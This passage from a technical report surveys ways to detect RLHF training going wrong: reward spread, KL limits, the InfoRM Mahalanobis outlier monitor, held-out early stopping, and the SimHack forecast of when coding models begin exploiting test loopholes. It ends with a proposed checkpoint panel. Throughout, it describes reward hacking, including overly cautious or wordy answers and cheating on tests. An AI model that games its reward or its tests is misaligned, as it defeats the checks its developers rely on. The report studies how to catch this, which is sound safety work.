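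The spread of rewards within a group can also shrink because the model is improving. If the model is right 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of 8 contain only correct answers, and these groups provide no training signal either. When rewards reflect correctness, a high average reward indicates that this is the cause. The average is less informative with a preference reward, because a group of high-scoring answers may be uniformly good or may all use the same rewarded style.

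KL divergence usually grows in both good and bad runs, so developers watch for a spike or set a limit. Verma suggests a limit of about 0.5. Any such limit needs to state whether it applies per token or per answer, since 0.5 nats per token amounts to 100 nats over a 200-token answer. A limit that works for one model may be wrong for another. Çağatan and Akgün found that training with a KL penalty kept their 6.9-billion-parameter model stable at a small KL divergence, and they infer that the useful amount varies with model size.

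KL divergence is more informative when a developer has already run the same recipe past the point where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a smooth curve as KL divergence grows, so that earlier run can show roughly where the next one will peak. The forecast becomes doubtful if the developer changes the reward model, the data or the training method.

Answer length is easy to record. Verma treats rising median length with flat accuracy as a bad sign, but this warning comes late by definition, because accuracy has already stopped improving. In dialogue experiments by Park and colleagues, answers had already grown much longer by the time the win rate peaked. Stable or falling length does not prove that a model is sound, since the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues shortened answers while factual accuracy fell.

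### Answers far from the starting model's

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for warning signs inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of numbers called a latent vector and computes the score from that vector. It is trained to retain only the information that predicts raters' choices.

The monitor begins with answers from the supervised model that RLHF started from. From their latent vectors, it computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. For each answer from the trained policy, with latent vector s, it then computes

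D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose a latent vector has two independent numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 0.5 in only the first number has a D² of 0.25, while one that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a D² of 25. If the starting model's vectors are normally distributed, only 1% of its answers have a D² above 9.2, so the second answer is an outlier.

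The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers that fall beyond this 1% threshold. If the policy still answered like the starting model, about 10 in 1,000 answers would fall beyond it, with the count usually between 4 and 16. A count of 150 would show that the policy has moved well outside its starting range.

The expected count of 10 depends on a normal distribution. To improve the fit, Miao and colleagues discard the starting answers farthest from the centre. This makes the usual spread look smaller and could raise the rate of chance outliers above 1%. A developer can check this rate by computing MOP on a fresh batch of answers from the starting model.

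Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as reward-hacked if they were overly cautious, missed the question, or were wordy or repetitive. The answers it labelled reward-hacked consistently lay far from the starting model's, while normal answers from the same policies stayed close. When a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. These policies also lost GPT-4-judged comparisons more often late in training.

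This is good evidence that a high MOP accompanies answers that GPT-4 rates poorly. It does not establish that MOP rises first, because the main results give no lead time over the win rate. Miao and colleagues point out that MOP rises sharply when outliers appear, but this follows from the definition of MOP as the share of outliers.

The validation also uses GPT-4 both to label bad answers and to judge win rates, so a fault that GPT-4 tends to overlook would be missing from both. The list of faults does not include unwarranted confidence, so the validation provides little evidence about calibration.

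MOP also does not measure how much the answers to a prompt vary, because it tests each answer separately. A policy that gave the same ordinary answer a thousand times could have a MOP of zero. The method also requires InfoRM, because outliers in the latent space of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to bad answers.

Miao and colleagues also subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training, which improved win rates. After such training, a low MOP is no longer independent evidence of health, because the policy was trained to keep that distance small.

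### Waiting for held-out scores to fall

The most direct way to monitor a run is to evaluate the model regularly on prompts outside the training set. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping an RLHF run when its held-out score falls twice in a row. They compared this rule with stopping when the training loss levels off and with stopping every run 65% of the way through.

| Stopping rule | Share of stopped runs that were bad (precision) | Share of bad runs stopped (recall) | Share of healthy runs stopped |
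|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

These figures come entirely from simulated runs, in which Zhang and colleagues used formulas, not a language model, to generate the loss and held-out scores. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others it kept rising, apart from random noise. Because a bad run was defined as one whose score falls, a rule that detects falling scores will do well. The loss-based rule had little chance of telling good runs from bad ones, because the simulated loss levelled off at about the same point in both. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs.

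The simulation is more useful as a guide to how often to evaluate. The rule saved 24.1% of the planned computing with evaluations every 5% of a run, 9.9% with evaluations every 15%, and 0.7% with evaluations every 30%. When the standard deviation of the random error in each score rose from 0.01 to 0.12, precision fell from 100% to 81% and recall from 100% to 70%.

Even a perfect version of this rule would act only after quality had peaked. If quality peaks 60% of the way through training and evaluations run every 15%, the second fall appears at 90%. The developer can still return to the checkpoint saved at the peak, so the rule limits the damage but does not predict it. If the chosen score is a win rate, a loss of variety may never trigger the rule.

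### Forecasts made before training

A forecast made before training starts would give the most notice. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to make such a forecast for coding models trained on checkable answers. They recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 models could exploit one of two loopholes in the tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole.

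How often a model cheated at the start did not determine when it reached onset, and some models with a higher initial rate took longer. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times when Deng and colleagues changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers sampled per problem.

Sampling may be one reason. If a model cheats on a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 28% chance of containing at least one cheating answer, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Larger groups therefore create more opportunities for cheating to be rewarded. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem made the onset earlier.

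The SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities that a model will answer each problem correctly, cheat or do something else. It draws a batch of simulated answers, updates the probabilities using patterns learned from earlier real runs, and repeats. After learning from 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of cheating for eight new training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had an error of 23.5% because onset varied widely between repeated runs.

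This advance notice allowed Deng and colleagues to find an ordering of the problems that nearly doubled the training time before cheating began. But the method requires earlier runs that failed in the same way and a detector that recognises the failure in each answer. A developer could not simply adapt the simulator to style collapse, which is a property of many answers together and lacks the clear definition that cheating on a test has.

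### Do variety and calibration fail first?

Variety and calibration can both deteriorate while the win rate is rising or steady, but the evidence does not show that either generally deteriorates before quality does.

Whether variety falls before win rate depends partly on when measurement starts. The Think lineage of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, but no fall in win rate against the base model followed. Within preference training, the best evidence on timing comes from the study by Shi and colleagues, in which entropy, a rough guide to variety, often changed direction at the same time as win probability.

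There is even less evidence on calibration. Comparisons of models before and after post-training show that calibration often gets worse as accuracy improves. Nobody appears to have published calibration error and win rate at closely spaced points in the same preference-training run, which would be needed to tell which changes first.

The order in which variety, calibration and win rate decline may not be well defined. With a strong enough KL penalty, quality can level off without a clear fall, so there may be no later drop in win rate for the other losses to predict. Developers should still measure variety and calibration because losing them affects users, whether or not the losses predict anything else.

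### A panel for successive checkpoints

These findings suggest combining statistics that are easy to compute with a fuller set of tests. Developers can record entropy, reward spread, KL divergence and length at every step, and run the fuller tests early if any of them changes suddenly. The following panel is one possible design. It has not been validated, and its limits are starting points to adjust for each product.

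The panel uses 500 open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, plans and advice, and 1,000 short factual questions with known answers. Every checkpoint gets the same prompts, so changes in the results come from the model. The prompts must stay out of the training data. The model writes 16 answers to each open-ended prompt at a fixed temperature. If it gives the same idea 90% of the time, four answers will all contain that idea in 66% of cases, but 16 answers will in only 19%. Larger samples make it easier to tell a strong habit from complete collapse. Each checkpoint must write new answers, because a fixed set of old ones would not reflect what the trained policy now writes.

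**Variety in meaning.** Another language model discards unusable answers and groups the rest by their main idea. The score is the effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ p log p), where p is the share of answers in each group. If 13 answers share one idea and three others each have their own, the score is 2.0, even though there are four groups. Unusable answers are discarded because otherwise a drop in mistakes can look like collapse. Each checkpoint should contribute the same number of usable answers per prompt, since larger samples tend to contain more ideas. People should check some of the groupings.

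In the calibration test, the model answers factual questions and states its confidence in each answer. The test measures accuracy, average confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE alone isn't enough because it can improve even when that separation doesn't. Style collapse makes repeated answers agree more often, so agreement is a poor substitute for stated confidence.

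The number of questions matters as much as the choice of measure. According to Verma, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. Verma selected checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, and a larger test later changed the ranking of checkpoints with similar scores.

To measure the **length-matched win rate**, a judge compares two answers to each open-ended prompt, one from the checkpoint and one from the starting model, chosen so that their lengths differ by at most 10%. This limits how much the judge can reward length alone. The developer should also report the ordinary win rate and the share of prompts with a suitable pair, because a wordy checkpoint's few short answers may not be typical of it. The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model, and people should judge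 a sample of the pairs.

A **word-frequency check** counts how many prompts produce each word in at least one answer and compares the counts with the starting model's. Counting prompts instead of total uses prevents one answer that repeats a word many times from looking like a general habit. Counting opening phrases and headings the same way can reveal a loss of variety across prompts. The check can find habits that nobody thought to look for, but testing 10,000 words at a 1% significance threshold would flag about 100 by chance. A flagged word is therefore a reason to investigate, for example by comparing the rewards of answers with and without it, as OpenAI did for "goblin".

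### When to act

A single bad reading should prompt another test, not an immediate stop. If four measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, at least one gives a false alarm at 19% of checkpoints. The chance that at least one of the four gives two false alarms in a row is about 1%. Comparing each reading only with the previous one can also cause false alarms, because when a score has levelled off and varies only through noise, three successive readings show two falls in a row one time in six.

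The developer should set limits relative to the starting model before the run begins. Reasonable first limits would be a 25% drop in the number of ideas, a 5-point increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a win rate 5 points below the best so far. If the model crosses any limit, the developer saves the checkpoint and repeats the measurements much sooner than planned. If it crosses the same limit again, the developer pauses the run and returns to the last checkpoint within all the limits.

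The following figures are invented to show the rule at work.

| | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, in standard deviations above the start | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Effective number of ideas | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Mean stated confidence | 70% | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Length-matched win rate against the start | 50% | 57% | 59% | 59% |
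| Prompts whose answers include "tapestry" | 6 | 9 | 31 | 38 |

At step 400, the number of ideas is 30% below its starting value, and the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 8 points to 15. The developer runs the panel again at step 450 instead of waiting until step 600. Both measurements cross their limits again, so the developer pauses the run and returns to step 200, even though the win rate and proxy reward gave no reason to stop.

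Returning to step 200 lowers the win rate by 2 points, which is within the margin of error for 500 comparisons. The developer can check whether the reward favors the word "tapestry" and confident wording before resuming training. For a model that only solves equations, the loss of variety might be acceptable, and the developer could drop the variety limit while keeping the calibration limit.
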